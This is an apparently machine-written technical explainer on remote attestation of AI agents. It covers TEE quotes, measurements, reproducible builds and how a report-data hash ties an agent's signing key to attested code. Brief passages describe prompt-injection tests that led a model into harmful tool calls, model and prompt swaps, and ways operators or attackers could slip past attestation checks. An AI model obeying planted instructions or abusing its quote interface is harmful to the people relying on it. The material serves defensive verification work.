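# Remote attestation of an AI agent's code and of where its keys were generated

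## What the two attestations claim, and the terms needed to follow them

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through other software. Outsiders can use remote attestation to check which code controls an agent's account or wallet, or produces its signatures, without taking the word of the operator, the person or company that runs the machine and deployed the agent. It depends on processors that can isolate a program from everything else on the machine, including the operator's administration software, and that hold signing keys the operator should not be able to reach.

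When an agent signs a message or a payment with an ordinary digital signature, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer holds the private key, but not which program holds it or how many copies exist. The key typically sits in a file or a configuration setting, so the operator, or anyone who steals the key, can use it to sign anything the agent could. In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite two figures: 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys (passwords that programs use to call a service), and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity of its own. They add that anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run many instances at once, so only a tie to particular hardware can make one instance unique.

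### Two claims, each needing the other

A chain of attestations supports two claims. The first, supported by code attestation, is that isolated hardware loaded a particular program. The second, supported by key attestation, is that a particular public key belongs to that program and nobody else holds the matching private key.

If an operator offers only code attestation, genuine evidence can show that the published agent is running on his server, but nothing connects that agent with the account that posts under its name. The operator can leave the attested agent idle and write the posts himself. If he offers only evidence that a key was generated inside isolated hardware and never left it, the program that uses the key might be a few lines long and sign whatever he sends it.

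The second claim also depends on the first. The hardware prevents outsiders from reading the program's memory, but it does not stop the program from sending the key out. To conclude that no copy exists, someone has to read the source code and find no path by which the key could leave. Code attestation is then needed to show that the machine is running that source code.

Both claims concern what code ran and who held the key, not whether the agent then acts well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for a model that scores grant proposals, where attestation can show that the declared model and scoring rubric processed an unaltered submission, but not that the score was good.

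### The hardware and what it signs

The isolated area is a **trusted execution environment**, or TEE. In the systems most relevant here, it is a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's software cannot read or change it. In *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a talk from the chip maker AMD, Powell (2022) says the designers assume that the company that owns the server may run malicious system software, attach malicious devices, misconfigure the platform, or alter the virtual machine's image before launch. They rely on the company only to start the virtual machine and keep it running.

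Since the host may alter the image before launch, isolation on its own is worth little. The processor might be guarding the wrong program very well. The hardware therefore computes a **measurement**, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration it loads. Powell gives AMD's method in slightly simplified form. The firmware keeps a running value LD, the launch digest, and for each page of memory it loads it computes

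LD := Hash(LD ‖ page ‖ metadata)

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a change of one byte in any page, or a change in the order of pages, produces a different final digest. The digest identifies the contents without describing them. It becomes useful once a checker has a **reference value**, the measurement to expect, which usually comes from rebuilding the published source code and hashing the result.

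The **quote** is the signed statement that contains the measurement. It also contains a small field, the **report data**, which the program inside the TEE can fill with any bytes it chooses. AMD's firmware does not interpret these bytes, according to Powell, and neither does Intel's; the hardware copies them into the quote and signs them with the rest. The signature therefore proves that the program in the TEE supplied the bytes. Their meaning depends on that program's code, which is one more reason to check the measurement first.

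An **attestation key** signs the quote. It belongs to the platform, and it is a different thing from the agent key, with which the agent signs its own messages. A stranger has no reason to believe in an attestation key as such, so the hardware maker vouches for it through a chain of certificates. Intel (2023), in the specification for its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), describes how the chain comes about:

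1. A small isolated program on the server, the quoting enclave, generates the attestation key and keeps the private half to itself.
2. A second enclave, which Intel has also written and signed, checks that the quoting enclave runs on the same machine. It then signs a hash of the attestation key's public half with a key that it derives from the processor and that is unique to that platform and its patch level.
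3. Intel publishes a certificate for this platform key, and the certificate leads up to Intel's root certificate.

A checker who has stored nothing but the root certificate in advance can thus verify a quote from a machine never seen before.

The last term is the **nonce**, a fresh random value that the checker sends and expects to find in the quote. Without it, an operator could record a quote from an honest run and present it for months afterwards. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the quote after the checker created the nonce, but the hardware may have collected the signed values much earlier, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. For example, a virtual machine that has run for three weeks can return a second-old quote containing a three-week-old launch measurement. Timestamps are an alternative in principle, but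 in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, under the operator's control.

### The parts of a quote

An Intel TDX quote in the common version 4 format has four main parts.

- The header takes 48 bytes and identifies the format, the type of TEE and the kind of attestation key.
- The body takes 584 bytes and holds the substance. One hash covers the virtual machine's initial contents, and four further registers hold hashes that software adds during boot and afterwards. Another hash covers the TDX module, the Intel software layer that guards the virtual machines. The body also has a set of attribute flags and, at the end, 64 bytes of report data.
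- The signature, made with the attestation key, covers the header and the body. The public half of the attestation key travels beside it.
- The certification data lets a checker confirm that key. It contains the quoting enclave's own report with the hash of the attestation key, the platform key's signature on that report, and the certificates up to Intel's root.

If the debug attribute flag is on, the host can read the virtual machine's memory and processor state, so the operator has access to its secrets. The quote still carries a valid signature and the right measurement, so checking only those would miss the problem. Intel says not to trust a virtual machine with this flag on.

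AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves provide the same things under other names. They differ mainly in the trust anchor, the party whose root certificate ends the chain.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the quote | TD quote | attestation report | attestation document |
| Measurement | hash of the initial contents, plus four registers that software extends | launch digest | six registers, the first a hash of the enclave image |
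| Field the program fills | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | optional public key, nonce and other data |
| Trust anchor | Intel | AMD | Amazon Web Services |

AMD's chain runs from its root certificate through an intermediate authority to a key that the chip derives from its own secret and its firmware versions. The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes an alternative signing key, which the platform obtains from AMD's key service and which AMD also vouches for.

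AWS signs Nitro attestation documents under a certificate authority that it runs itself, and it also owns the servers. A Nitro document can protect an outsider against the AWS customer who deployed the agent, but it offers no independent protection against AWS. AMD's design, by contrast, treats the cloud provider as a possible attacker. The difference may not matter much to someone who mainly worries that a developer is impersonating his own agent.

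### Who plays which part

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has fixed a vocabulary for all this in RFC 9334, the document by Birkholz and colleagues. It is an informational text, with definitions and requirements but no protocol of its own. Its word for a quote is evidence, and it distributes the work over roles:

- The **attester** produces the evidence. Here that is the machine with the TEE.
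- The **verifier** appraises the evidence against a policy and issues a result.
- The **relying party** uses the result to decide something, such as whether to accept a payment or release a secret.
- The **endorser**, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign correctly.
- The **reference value provider** supplies the measurements to compare against.

Within the attester, RFC 9334 separates the environment that measures from the environment being measured, and requires enough isolation between them that the measured environment cannot forge evidence about itself. An agent is always in the measured environment. It can request a quote and fill in the report data, but it cannot control the measurement. The IETF draft *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), which applies this vocabulary to AMD's chips, therefore assigns the attester role to specialized hardware that runs only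 AMD-signed firmware.

One party may hold several roles. A relying party can verify the quote itself, which leaves it with one fewer party to trust. It can also forward the quote to a verification service, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer's background check, or accept a signed result that the agent fetched from the service beforehand, which they compare to a passport. With either use of the service, a dishonest or compromised verifier can approve any quote. Some combinations of roles defeat the purpose of attestation. For example, an operator who runs the verification service and also supplies the reference values, with no published source behind them, is certifying himself.

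### One check from start to finish

Suppose an online marketplace wants to know whether the trading agent it is connected to is the version whose source code the developer has published. The agent runs on an Intel TDX machine, and the marketplace does the verification itself.

1. The marketplace draws 32 random bytes as a nonce and sends them to the agent. It has to trust its own random number generator and nothing else yet.
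2. The agent's program copies the nonce into the report data and requests a report. The TDX module gathers the measurements, and the processor adds an authentication code that only an enclave on the same machine can check. Here the marketplace trusts Intel's chip and module to measure correctly and to keep the operator out.
3. The quoting enclave checks the authentication code and signs the report with the attestation key, which turns the report into a quote. The marketplace now trusts that this key has stayed inside the enclave. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can forge evidence, as Birkholz and colleagues warn.
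4. The quote travels through the operator's host and network. This step requires no trust except for delivery, because changing a single byte of the header or body invalidates the signature.
5. The marketplace follows the certificates up to Intel's root and consults Intel's revocation lists. It confirms the quoting enclave's identity, compares the hash that the platform key signed with the attestation key in the quote, and verifies the signature on the quote. It trusts Intel to certify only keys from genuine processors.
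6. It looks at the platform's patch level. Intel's verification library returns a graded answer here, with results such as "up to date", "out of date" and "revoked", and the marketplace has to decide whether an outdated machine is acceptable and for how long.
7. It reads the body. The debug flag must be off, the measurements must equal the reference values, and the report data must contain the nonce. For the reference values it trusts whoever computed them, or its own rebuild of the source.

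The seventh step is easy to leave out. Intel's library confirms only that the quote comes from a TDX machine at a certain patch level. Intel leaves it to the verifier to check the measurements and the rest of the body. A service that relies only on the library's success code knows only that some program is running in a genuine TEE. The operator could run an altered version of the agent and still pass the library's check.

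With all seven steps in place, the simpler deceptions fail. If an operator edits the program, its measurement changes. If he replays an old quote, the nonce is wrong, and if he imitates the hardware in software, he has no key that Intel has certified. The marketplace still does not have the agent's public key, so it cannot recognize the agent's signature on a later order. Key attestation can start by putting a hash of a public key in the half of the report data that the nonce leaves free. In reports from Contrast, a product for running confidential workloads, the field already holds a digest of the checker's nonce together with the machine's public key for encrypted connections, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*.

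Even after a complete check, the marketplace does not know where the machine is or who has physical access to it. The certificate chain covers every genuine processor from the maker, whether it is in a guarded data center or the operator's basement. Birkholz and colleagues note that possession of a device makes further attacks possible, so a verifier may want to accept only particular machines whose keys it has recorded in advance. This requirement is awkward when the suspect is the agent's own operator, who often chooses the machine.

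## How the first attestation identifies the agent's code

The marketplace in the example finished its check by comparing the measurement in the quote with a reference value. This comparison is only as reliable as the reference value, so ideally the marketplace would compute that value itself.

### From published source to a matching hash

Suppose the developer has published the trading agent's source code at a fixed version, together with build instructions. A build compiles the source and its third-party libraries into an image, the file from which the virtual machine starts. The operator loads this image, and the quote contains its hash. The marketplace runs the same build on its own computer, computes the hash of the resulting image, and compares it with the one in the quote, without needing to see the operator's copy.

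The comparison succeeds only if the two builds are bit-for-bit identical. Software with this property has a **reproducible build**. *Dstack* (2025), a paper on a framework for running containers in TEEs, points out that without a reproducible build, a quote proves which artifact is running but not that it came from the developer's published source code.

Few users would go to this trouble. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few skilled people could rebuild a program and publish the measurement for everyone else. Ordinary users would then have to trust those people rather than the operator's word.

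A checker often has to compare several hashes. According to *Attestation Integration*, documentation from the hosting company Phala, the initial hash of Phala's TDX machines on Google's cloud covers only the virtual firmware. Further registers hold hashes of the kernel, its boot parameters and the startup scripts, and the last register includes a hash of the application's configuration. A checker who compares only the initial hash would know which firmware started the machine but nothing about the agent.

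*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two other ways to extend the measurement beyond launch. In the first, the host puts the hash of a container policy in a field of the quote. The policy lists the digests of the container images allowed to run, and a small policy engine inside the virtual machine refuses any policy that does not match the hash. The checker has to compare the launch measurement (to know that the policy engine is genuine), the policy hash, and the image digest inside the policy. The second uses Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as programs open them and logs the hashes. The kernel adds each log entry to a running hash in a register that the guest's software cannot return to an earlier value. The checker can therefore confirm that nobody has edited the log, then check each file listed in it and, for instance, reject a library version with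 a known flaw.

In both cases software, not the chip, does the later hashing. The checker can rely on it because an earlier hash covers that software.

### When the rebuild gives a different hash

A mismatch does not reveal its cause, because a timestamp added by the compiler and a backdoor added by the developer both change the whole hash. If untampered builds never match, a checker can either reject every untampered agent or trust the hash the developer supplies. With a trusted hash, attestation still shows that the cloud provider has not altered the developer's image, but it does not protect against the developer, who is often also the AI agent's operator.

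Wilde and colleagues examined 115 TEE deployments to find out how common this is. Of these, 88 lacked published source code, a reference to compare with, or both. The team tried to rebuild the other 27 and reproduced seven from public documentation and three more after the developers supplied missing details, which left about 91% of the 115 unreproduced. The sample doesn't represent AI agents very well. Over four fifths of the deployments ran on SGX, an older Intel TEE that isolates a single process, and more than a quarter were academic projects, none of which the team reproduced. Still, 88% of the 84 non-academic deployments were not reproduced either.

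The choice of build tools seems to matter more for reproducibility than the choice of chip. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed to fix every dependency, such as Nix or Bazel, were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no stated build system. These numbers are small, but the association between build system and reproducibility was statistically significant (p = 0.012), while the association with the type of TEE was not.

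Many of the mismatches had mundane causes. The team could reproduce Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential ledgers, only after its developers revealed the folder path on their build server. The documentation for Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the team matched the release only by recreating the developers' Debian 11 environment. SGX versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server generate a new certificate during each build and include it in the measured part, so no two builds can match.

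The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain advertised as offering private contracts, is intentionally not reproducible because its developers sign the program with an undisclosed key. Wilde and colleagues reproduced the newer version for AMD's SEV-SNP. For the TDX version, the initial hash and one register matched but three registers did not, and nobody has explained why.

Ten of the twelve SGX developers the team interviewed said they neither prioritized nor considered reproducibility. One participant, however, saw it as essential: "It's not a feature. It's an assumption."

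### Signed provenance, transparency logs and attested builds

Several methods spare the checker the work of rebuilding, and each asks him to trust someone or something else in return.

**Signed build provenance** is a build service's signed statement that it built the image with a given hash from a given version of the source. The checker verifies one signature and does not need the build to be deterministic, but must trust the service, its administrators and anyone who can use its signing key.

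A **transparency log** is a public list to which its keeper can only add. If users' software refuses any image whose hash is missing from the log, an operator can't secretly run a special version for one victim. The operator could still log a malicious image, but the entry would remain there for investigators to find. The log does not tie a hash to any source code. WhatsApp uses such a log for its message summaries, which a language model writes inside TEEs at its parent company, Meta. According to an audit by NCC Group (2025), the network company Cloudflare keeps the log, which covers hashes of the model's prompts as well as TEE images. Another audit, by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that Meta had added provenance checks to its build process but that full reproducibility remained difficult (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Outsiders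 can therefore check that an image is in the log more easily than they can confirm what it was built from.

In an **attested build**, the compiler runs inside a TEE. The TEE's quote contains hashes of the source code and the finished program, so a checker can link the two without rebuilding the program. *Kettle* (2026) describes one such system, whose signatures trace back to the chip maker rather than to keys that the build service controls. The checker still has to know that the build program in the TEE can be trusted. In *Kettle*, the checker rebuilds this build program from public source and puts its measurement on a list of accepted values. Only the build program has to be reproducible, rather than every release of every agent.

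A more experimental method replaces the TEE with a zero-knowledge proof that a particular compiler turned this source into this program. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) notes that rebuilding requires the complete set of build tools, a deterministic environment and about as much computing power as the original build. The proof would free the checker from all three requirements.

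All of these methods still require trusting the compiler. Imamura notes that a malicious build tool defeats an attested build even when the quote identifies the tool correctly. Reproducible builds have the same weakness, since two people who use the same malicious compiler will get identical binaries that contain its backdoor.

### What follows from a match, and from the hash of hidden code

A valid quote with a matching measurement shows that the machine loaded the same bytes that somebody hashed to get the reference value. If the build is reproducible, those bytes are what the published source produces. If someone has also audited that source, the marketplace can say that the machine loaded the audited code. The attestation itself is not evidence of an audit, because unaudited code can also produce a matching measurement.

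Bicakci writes that a successful check gives evidence that the system "was launched with" the approved software. The past tense matters because an agent that later rewrites itself or takes in new instructions still has the same launch measurement. The strength of the evidence also depends partly on whether the list of approved measurements is up to date.

If the source code is secret, a stranger can't compute the reference value and has to get it from the developer. According to Imamura, the stranger can then confirm only that something with this hash is running. Imamura cites Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 point that a program's hash identifies the program without guaranteeing any property of it. The stranger can still tell whether the program is the same one as last month, or whether two servers run identical copies. If he trusts an auditor who has seen the code, he can also check that the version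 in use is the one the auditor saw, and Imamura proposes automated audits inside a TEE for this purpose. But he can't tell from the hash alone whether the program contains an AI agent at all.

A checker is better off if the compiled program is public and only the source is secret, because they can then hash the program themselves and reverse-engineer it, though that is laborious. A hash can also reveal a secret input if the input is easy to guess. Anyone who suspects what a short, secret system prompt says can hash their guess and compare the hashes.

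### Which parts of an agent the measurement covers

Knowing an ordinary program's code is usually enough to know how it will behave. An agent's behavior also depends on model weights, written instructions and services run by other companies, and much of this arrives after the hardware has finished measuring.

The audit of WhatsApp's system found that the virtual machine read a settings file after the launch measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to load extra code at startup, for example to copy every message to a secret server, and the quote would still have been valid. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain. Trail of Bits also found a similar gap in the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The host could have used false tables to invent devices with access to protected memory. Meta's new boot program checks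 the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

The following table goes through an agent's parts. It assumes that the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine and that the checker compares all the boot registers, not just the initial hash.

| Part | Does the launch measurement normally cover it? | What can fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system image | Yes | – |
| Agent loop, the program that calls the model and carries out its choices | Yes, if it is in the image or in a container that the image or a measured policy pins | Comparing the container's digest |
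| Tools | Yes for code in the image, no for services elsewhere | Attestation by the tool's own server |
| System prompt | Only if it is a file in the image | A hash taken when the program loads it |
| Startup settings | Often not | Moving them into the image, or strict validation |
| Memory store | No | Encryption, plus a counter that exposes old copies |
| Model weights | Usually not, because the program loads them later | An expected hash in the image, which the program enforces |
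| Adapters, small files that adjust a model's weights | Usually not | The same check for each adapter |
| Remote model interface | The calling code, but not the model that answers | Attestation by the model's host |
| GPU | No | The GPU's own attestation report, tied to the quote |

Most people would not want to put the weights in a boot image because they are so large, but the image can contain their hash and a few lines of code that reject any file with a different hash. The measurement then covers the weights indirectly, because nobody can change the expected hash or remove the check without changing the image. The same method works for prompts and adapters. It doesn't work for memory, because nobody can say in advance what an agent will learn. At best, a checker can get evidence that only the agent wrote to its memory.

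The largest gap in what the measurement covers is the remote model. If an agent sends its questions to a commercial model over the internet, as the early agent TEE_HEE did, the measured program may do little more than pass text between that model and an account. The model's provider could replace or alter the model without changing the agent's quote. A design may also leave a gap on purpose. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a scheme that measures a public program containing the safety filter and allows private material to enter after launch.

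### Measuring in layers: Omega

Omega, a research system from the Technical University of Munich and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, is meant to close most of these gaps at once. Bodea, Misono and colleagues designed it to run many agents inside one SEV-SNP virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU for the language model (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, ranks Omega among the more complete designs for attested agent identity.

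Omega splits the virtual machine into privilege levels. A small trusted monitor runs at the highest level, the platform software and the orchestrator that manages the agents run at the next, and the agents and the model run at the lowest. The measurements follow this order.

When the platform starts, AMD's hardware measures only the monitor. The monitor hashes the firmware and loads it, and the firmware does the same for the platform's kernel. These hashes go into a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to record what they have booted. The monitor also contains the reference values, and the boot stops if a hash doesn't match its reference value. The platform then checks the GPU's own attestation and opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.

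A new user sends a nonce once. The platform requests a quote from AMD's hardware and puts three items in the report data: the nonce, a hash of the GPU's attestation report, and a hash of a public key for the encrypted connection to the user. Because AMD's signature covers the hash of the GPU report, a dishonest host can't pair a genuine quote with a report from another GPU.

When an agent first runs, the platform fetches its code, model, adapters and policy (the rules for what it may do) from a registry, hashes each of them, and stores the hashes in protected memory. For each request, it also hashes the user's input, the user's own policy and the answer. It then returns what Bodea and colleagues call a **differential attestation report**, which combines the new hashes with the stored ones and a fresh nonce. Reusing the stored hashes avoids hashing the same model again for each request.

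The measurements suggest that storing earlier results saves a good deal of time. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds on average, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. An agent that repeated every step would spend nearly 26 seconds on attestation for each request. If it stored the results for the platform, model and agent, each later request would need only about 0.2 seconds. A larger model would presumably take longer to attest the first time, since hashing time grows with file size.

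Omega's prototype lacks the isolation between privilege levels that the design calls for, and the team also evaluated it without the measured boot. Both are essential to the argument, because the isolation is meant to stop a compromised platform from rewriting the virtual TPM's records. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the agents' running time. Their comparison of Omega's overall speed with other setups leaves out the time for computing measurements.

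The reports cover the policies, so a user can know which limits the platform enforced as well as which agent ran. The orchestrator applies the limits outside the agent, so nothing the model writes can override them. In tests with simulated tools, instructions planted in the model's context led it to make harmful tool calls in 98% of cases. The policies blocked all of these calls, although for one of the five kinds of attack, blocking depended on the user refusing to confirm the action.

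Bodea and colleagues name attestation as their defense against malicious tool servers, but their protocol's list of measured components doesn't include external tools. They also assume that a validated component behaves as its measurement implies, so a model with a hidden flaw would pass as long as it was the expected model.

### Hash checks without hardware: Agent Trust Infrastructure

A system can compare the same hashes without a TEE. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) built security checks for agents that work together across organizations. Just before an agent's model runs, a stage called the attestation plane compares the current model with the approved one, a web-search tool's module and function name with the approved ones, and a SHA-256 hash of the system prompt with a stored hash.

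One experiment simulated a federation of universities and ran each attack up to 75 times with the check and without it. When the attacker swapped the model, the check stopped every attempt. Without it, every attempt succeeded, because the substitute did its job normally and its behavior didn't reveal the swap. The check also raised the share of attacks stopped from 27% to 100% for a replaced prompt and from 81% to 100% for a poisoned tool. The tool check might be easier to evade than it was in these tests, since it looks at names, and an edited function could keep its name.

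These checks cover the model and the prompt, two of the parts a launch measurement most often misses. But Nguyen and Husain write that the checks are plain comparisons inside the same process, not signed reports, and that full remote attestation would also measure the program file, the container and the host. In their simulation, all eight organizations share one process, so there is no remote party to convince.

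In the software package that Nguyen and Husain released separately, an agent's identity token can also list its approved model, tools and prompt hash, and each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is currently running. The caller's host produces this report, and they acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify it. Their test results come from the simulation, not the package.

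An organization can use such checks to catch an employee or intruder who changes an agent's prompt on a machine that hasn't otherwise been tampered with. The checks don't protect a stranger from the operator, who controls the program that does the hashing and can make it report any value. In Omega's design, the operator would also have to defeat AMD's hardware, because the first hash in the series comes from the chip. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware-backed attestation to strengthen their own system. To combine the two approaches, a TEE could measure the program that checks the prompt, and that program could then check the prompt on every request.

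## How the second attestation ties a key to that code

The marketplace can now check which program its trading agent runs, but it also has to decide whether an order signed with a particular key comes from that program. The operator might have generated the key on his laptop, loaded it into the agent and kept a copy. Intel's and AMD's hardware doesn't record in its quotes where an agent key came from, so the marketplace has to infer this from the report data and the program's source code.

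### The argument from report data to a key's origin

Let K be the public key that verifies the agent's orders. The argument that K's private half originated inside the TEE has five premises:

1. The hardware signs whatever the program puts in the report data, together with the program's measurement.
2. The measurement equals the reference value, so the published program is the one that filled the field.
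3. The published source writes a hash there only after generating a new key pair inside the TEE, and it always hashes the new public key.
4. The source never sends the private key out, and the hardware stops everyone else from reading it.
5. The report data in this quote contains the hash of K.

So the program generated K's private half inside the TEE, and nobody outside has a copy. If the agent then signs a fresh challenge and the signature verifies under K, the marketplace has proof of possession and can conclude that the attested program signed the challenge. The same argument would apply to an account password that the program generates for itself.

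The hardware supports only part of this argument. It doesn't detect the program generating a key, so premise 3 and the first half of premise 4 depend on people who have read the source code. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko et al., 2026) makes the same point about SEV-SNP, where a valid quote can authenticate a hash without showing how the program generated the corresponding key or whether anyone else holds it.

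An operator could change one line so that the agent reads its key from a settings file instead of generating it. The report data would still contain the hash of K, the hardware would still sign it, and the agent could still answer challenges. Only the measurement would differ. If the published program already accepts a key from a settings file that the hardware doesn't measure, even the measurement would be the same.

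In *New Version Notification for draft-reddy-rats-key-binding-00.txt*, a message to an IETF mailing list, Fossati (2026) calls this kind of evidence indirect, because the checker must recognize the measurement as belonging to a program that handles keys properly. Direct evidence would come from a dedicated component that generates and stores keys, refuses to export them, and confirms that only the program presenting the evidence can request signatures. Fossati wrote in March 2026 that he knew of no publicly available component like this. His team used the indirect method. Inside a confidential virtual machine, they wrote a short statement containing the key, hashed it, and passed the hash to the quote interface in place of a nonce. Existing interfaces accept a fixed-size value like this, so the hardware needed no changes.

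In the IETF draft *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)*, Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) object to this method because a process inside the TEE might take a made-up statement about a key from an untrusted caller and have the hardware sign its hash. The hardware indeed wouldn't detect this, but a checker who has compared the measurement and read the source would know whether the program accepts such statements.

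The objection is stronger when one TEE runs many programs. In a confidential virtual machine, any process with access to the quote interface can fill in the report data, so premise 3 has to hold for every such process. This is harder to ensure when an AI agent can run shell commands, because an attacker might get the model to request a quote over a key the attacker chose.

A relying party has to go through the argument only once for each key. Takayama (2026), in *Implementation experience*, describes a working sequence for TEEP, a protocol for managing software in TEEs. (TEEP calls its management program an "agent", but no AI is involved.)

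1. The program starts inside the TEE and generates a signing key pair.
2. It contacts a server, which replies with a challenge.
3. It requests evidence that covers both its public key and the challenge.
4. It sends the evidence to the server in a message signed with the new key.
5. The server has a verifier check the evidence, then uses the key in the evidence to verify the signature on the message. It also checks that the challenge is the right one and still fresh.
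6. The server stores the key as trusted.

Once the server has verified the evidence for a key, an ordinary signature made with that key is enough. Takayama's server requests evidence only when it doesn't already have the program's key. This adds an exchange of messages at first contact, but later contacts need no attestation. The prototype used simplified evidence rather than a hardware quote, so it tested the order of the messages but not the protection of the key.

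### Hardware security modules can report a key's origin

A **hardware security module**, or HSM, is a device that stores keys and uses them on request. A program outside sends in some data and gets back a signature. Because the module's own firmware creates and stores the keys, it can also record what has happened to them. Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules*, propose a common format for such records. Four of the attributes in it concern the protection of a key:

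- "Extractable" records whether the key can leave the module.
- "Sensitive" records that the key's value can't leave in plaintext.
- "Never-extractable" records that the key has been impossible to export for its whole life.
- "Local" records whether the module generated the key or imported it.

A key that isn't extractable today may still have a copy elsewhere, because the module could have imported it or exported it earlier. To rule out copies, a checker should look for both "local" and "never-extractable".

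Certification authorities can use these records to check that an applicant's key is in an HSM, which they must do before issuing some kinds of certificate, such as those for signing software. The HSM signs its record with an attestation key whose certificate usually chains up to the vendor. The authority has to trust the vendor's firmware but doesn't have to read any source code.

However, the attributes in Fiset and colleagues' format don't identify the program that requests signatures, so the operator could still use a local, never-extractable key to sign anything.

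| | Quote from a TEE | Record from an HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Which program uses the key? | The measurement identifies it | Not reported |
| Where did the key come from? | The checker infers it from the source code | The firmware reports it |
| Whom does the checker trust about the key's origin? | The chip maker and whoever read the source | The module's vendor |

### Three key origins in Microsoft's proposal

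Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (April 26, 2026) is a design proposal for AgentMesh, the identity system in Microsoft's toolkit for AI agents. AgentMesh agents already sign with their own keys, but a relying party can't tell how an agent's key is held. The proposal would let the relying party distinguish three origins for the key.

| Origin | How the agent gets its key | Who else might hold it | Microsoft's assessment |
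|---|---|---|---|
| `tee_generated` | The program generates it inside the TEE, and the quote covers a hash of the public half | Nobody, if the five premises hold | Strongest on where the key resides, but requires a registration procedure |
| `skr` (secure key release) | A key service releases it after the TEE passes attestation | The key service, and whoever created the key | Preferred for production on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
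| `local` | As before, as ordinary software | Anyone who can read the file or setting | Fallback with no extra trust |

The preferred option for production, a released key, therefore doesn't give outsiders the strongest evidence. It lets the agent get the same key back after a restart and, if the release policy allows it, after an update. But premise 3 no longer holds. A quote over a released key shows that the TEE had the key, not that the key existed nowhere else. The marketplace would need to know who created the key, whether the key service can export it, and which measurements the release policy accepts. In the first version, Microsoft would run both the key service and the service that verifies the quotes.

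A checker might also have trouble telling which origin applies, because the hash that Microsoft wants in the report data has no field for key origin. If one program can use any of the three methods, the checker can't tell from its measurement alone which it used this time. The checker would also need a measured setting that selects the method, or source code that never requests a quote over a local key. Microsoft addresses a related danger, writing that a production system must not silently fall back to a local key when its operator has configured it to require a TEE. If a policy requires attestation and attestation fails, the connection should fail too.

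*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) uses another scale, which grades how well an agent's key is protected, regardless of the key's origin. Level 0 is a software key, and level 1 is a key in the operating system's key store. At level 2, the key is in a dedicated chip, but nothing isolates the software on the host. Level 3 requires a TEE that protects both the key and the agent's code, with a measurement of the program that runs the agent. Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation.

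The levels don't correspond to key origins. In Ganesan's cloud version, a key service that releases keys to an environment with the right measurement counts as level 3, the top level. Both `skr` and `tee_generated` keys could therefore reach it, although only `tee_generated` gives evidence that no copy of the key ever existed outside the environment. A relying party worried about the operator would want to know the key's origin as well as its level.

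### The report-data hash, field by field

Microsoft's proposal computes the report data as follows, where ‖ again means joining the pieces end to end:

SHA-256( "agentmesh-attest-v1" ‖ len(agent) ‖ agent ‖ len(challenge) ‖ challenge ‖ nonce ‖ hash of public key )

Here "agent" is the agent's identifier, "challenge" is an identifier for this handshake, and each length is a two-byte number. Suppose the agent's identifier is "ab", the handshake's identifier is "c", and the nonce has 32 bytes. The input to the hash then has 90 bytes. The table shows the letters and lengths in hexadecimal, where "a", "b" and "c" are 61, 62 and 63.

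| Field | Bytes in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | 19 bytes of text | Passing off a hash from another protocol, or a later version, as one of these |
| Agent identifier with length | 00 02 61 62 | Presenting another agent's quote |
| Handshake identifier with length | 00 01 63 | Using a quote from another handshake |
| Nonce | 32 random bytes | Replaying an old quote |
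| Hash of the public key | 32 bytes | Swapping in a different key |

The hash is 32 bytes long and fits in half of the report data. The checker can't recover the fields from the hash, so it hashes the values it expects in the same way and compares the results. If any field differs, the hashes won't match.

Without the lengths, an agent called "ab" in a handshake called "c" would contribute the bytes 61 62 63, and so would an agent called "a" in a handshake called "bc". With the same nonce and key, the two hashes would be identical, so an attacker could present a quote for agent "a" as a quote for agent "ab", and the checker would credit the key to the wrong agent. With the lengths, the first pair becomes 00 02 61 62 00 01 63 and the second becomes 00 01 61 00 02 62 63. The nonce needs no length because the field after it is always 32 bytes, so the checker can find the boundary by counting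 back from the end.

Microsoft writes that the hash prevents replay, key swapping and relay, in which an attacker passes on a genuine quote from another machine. The relay claim is the most doubtful, because Sardar and colleagues report relay attacks on connection protocols that bind a nonce and a public key in a similar way.

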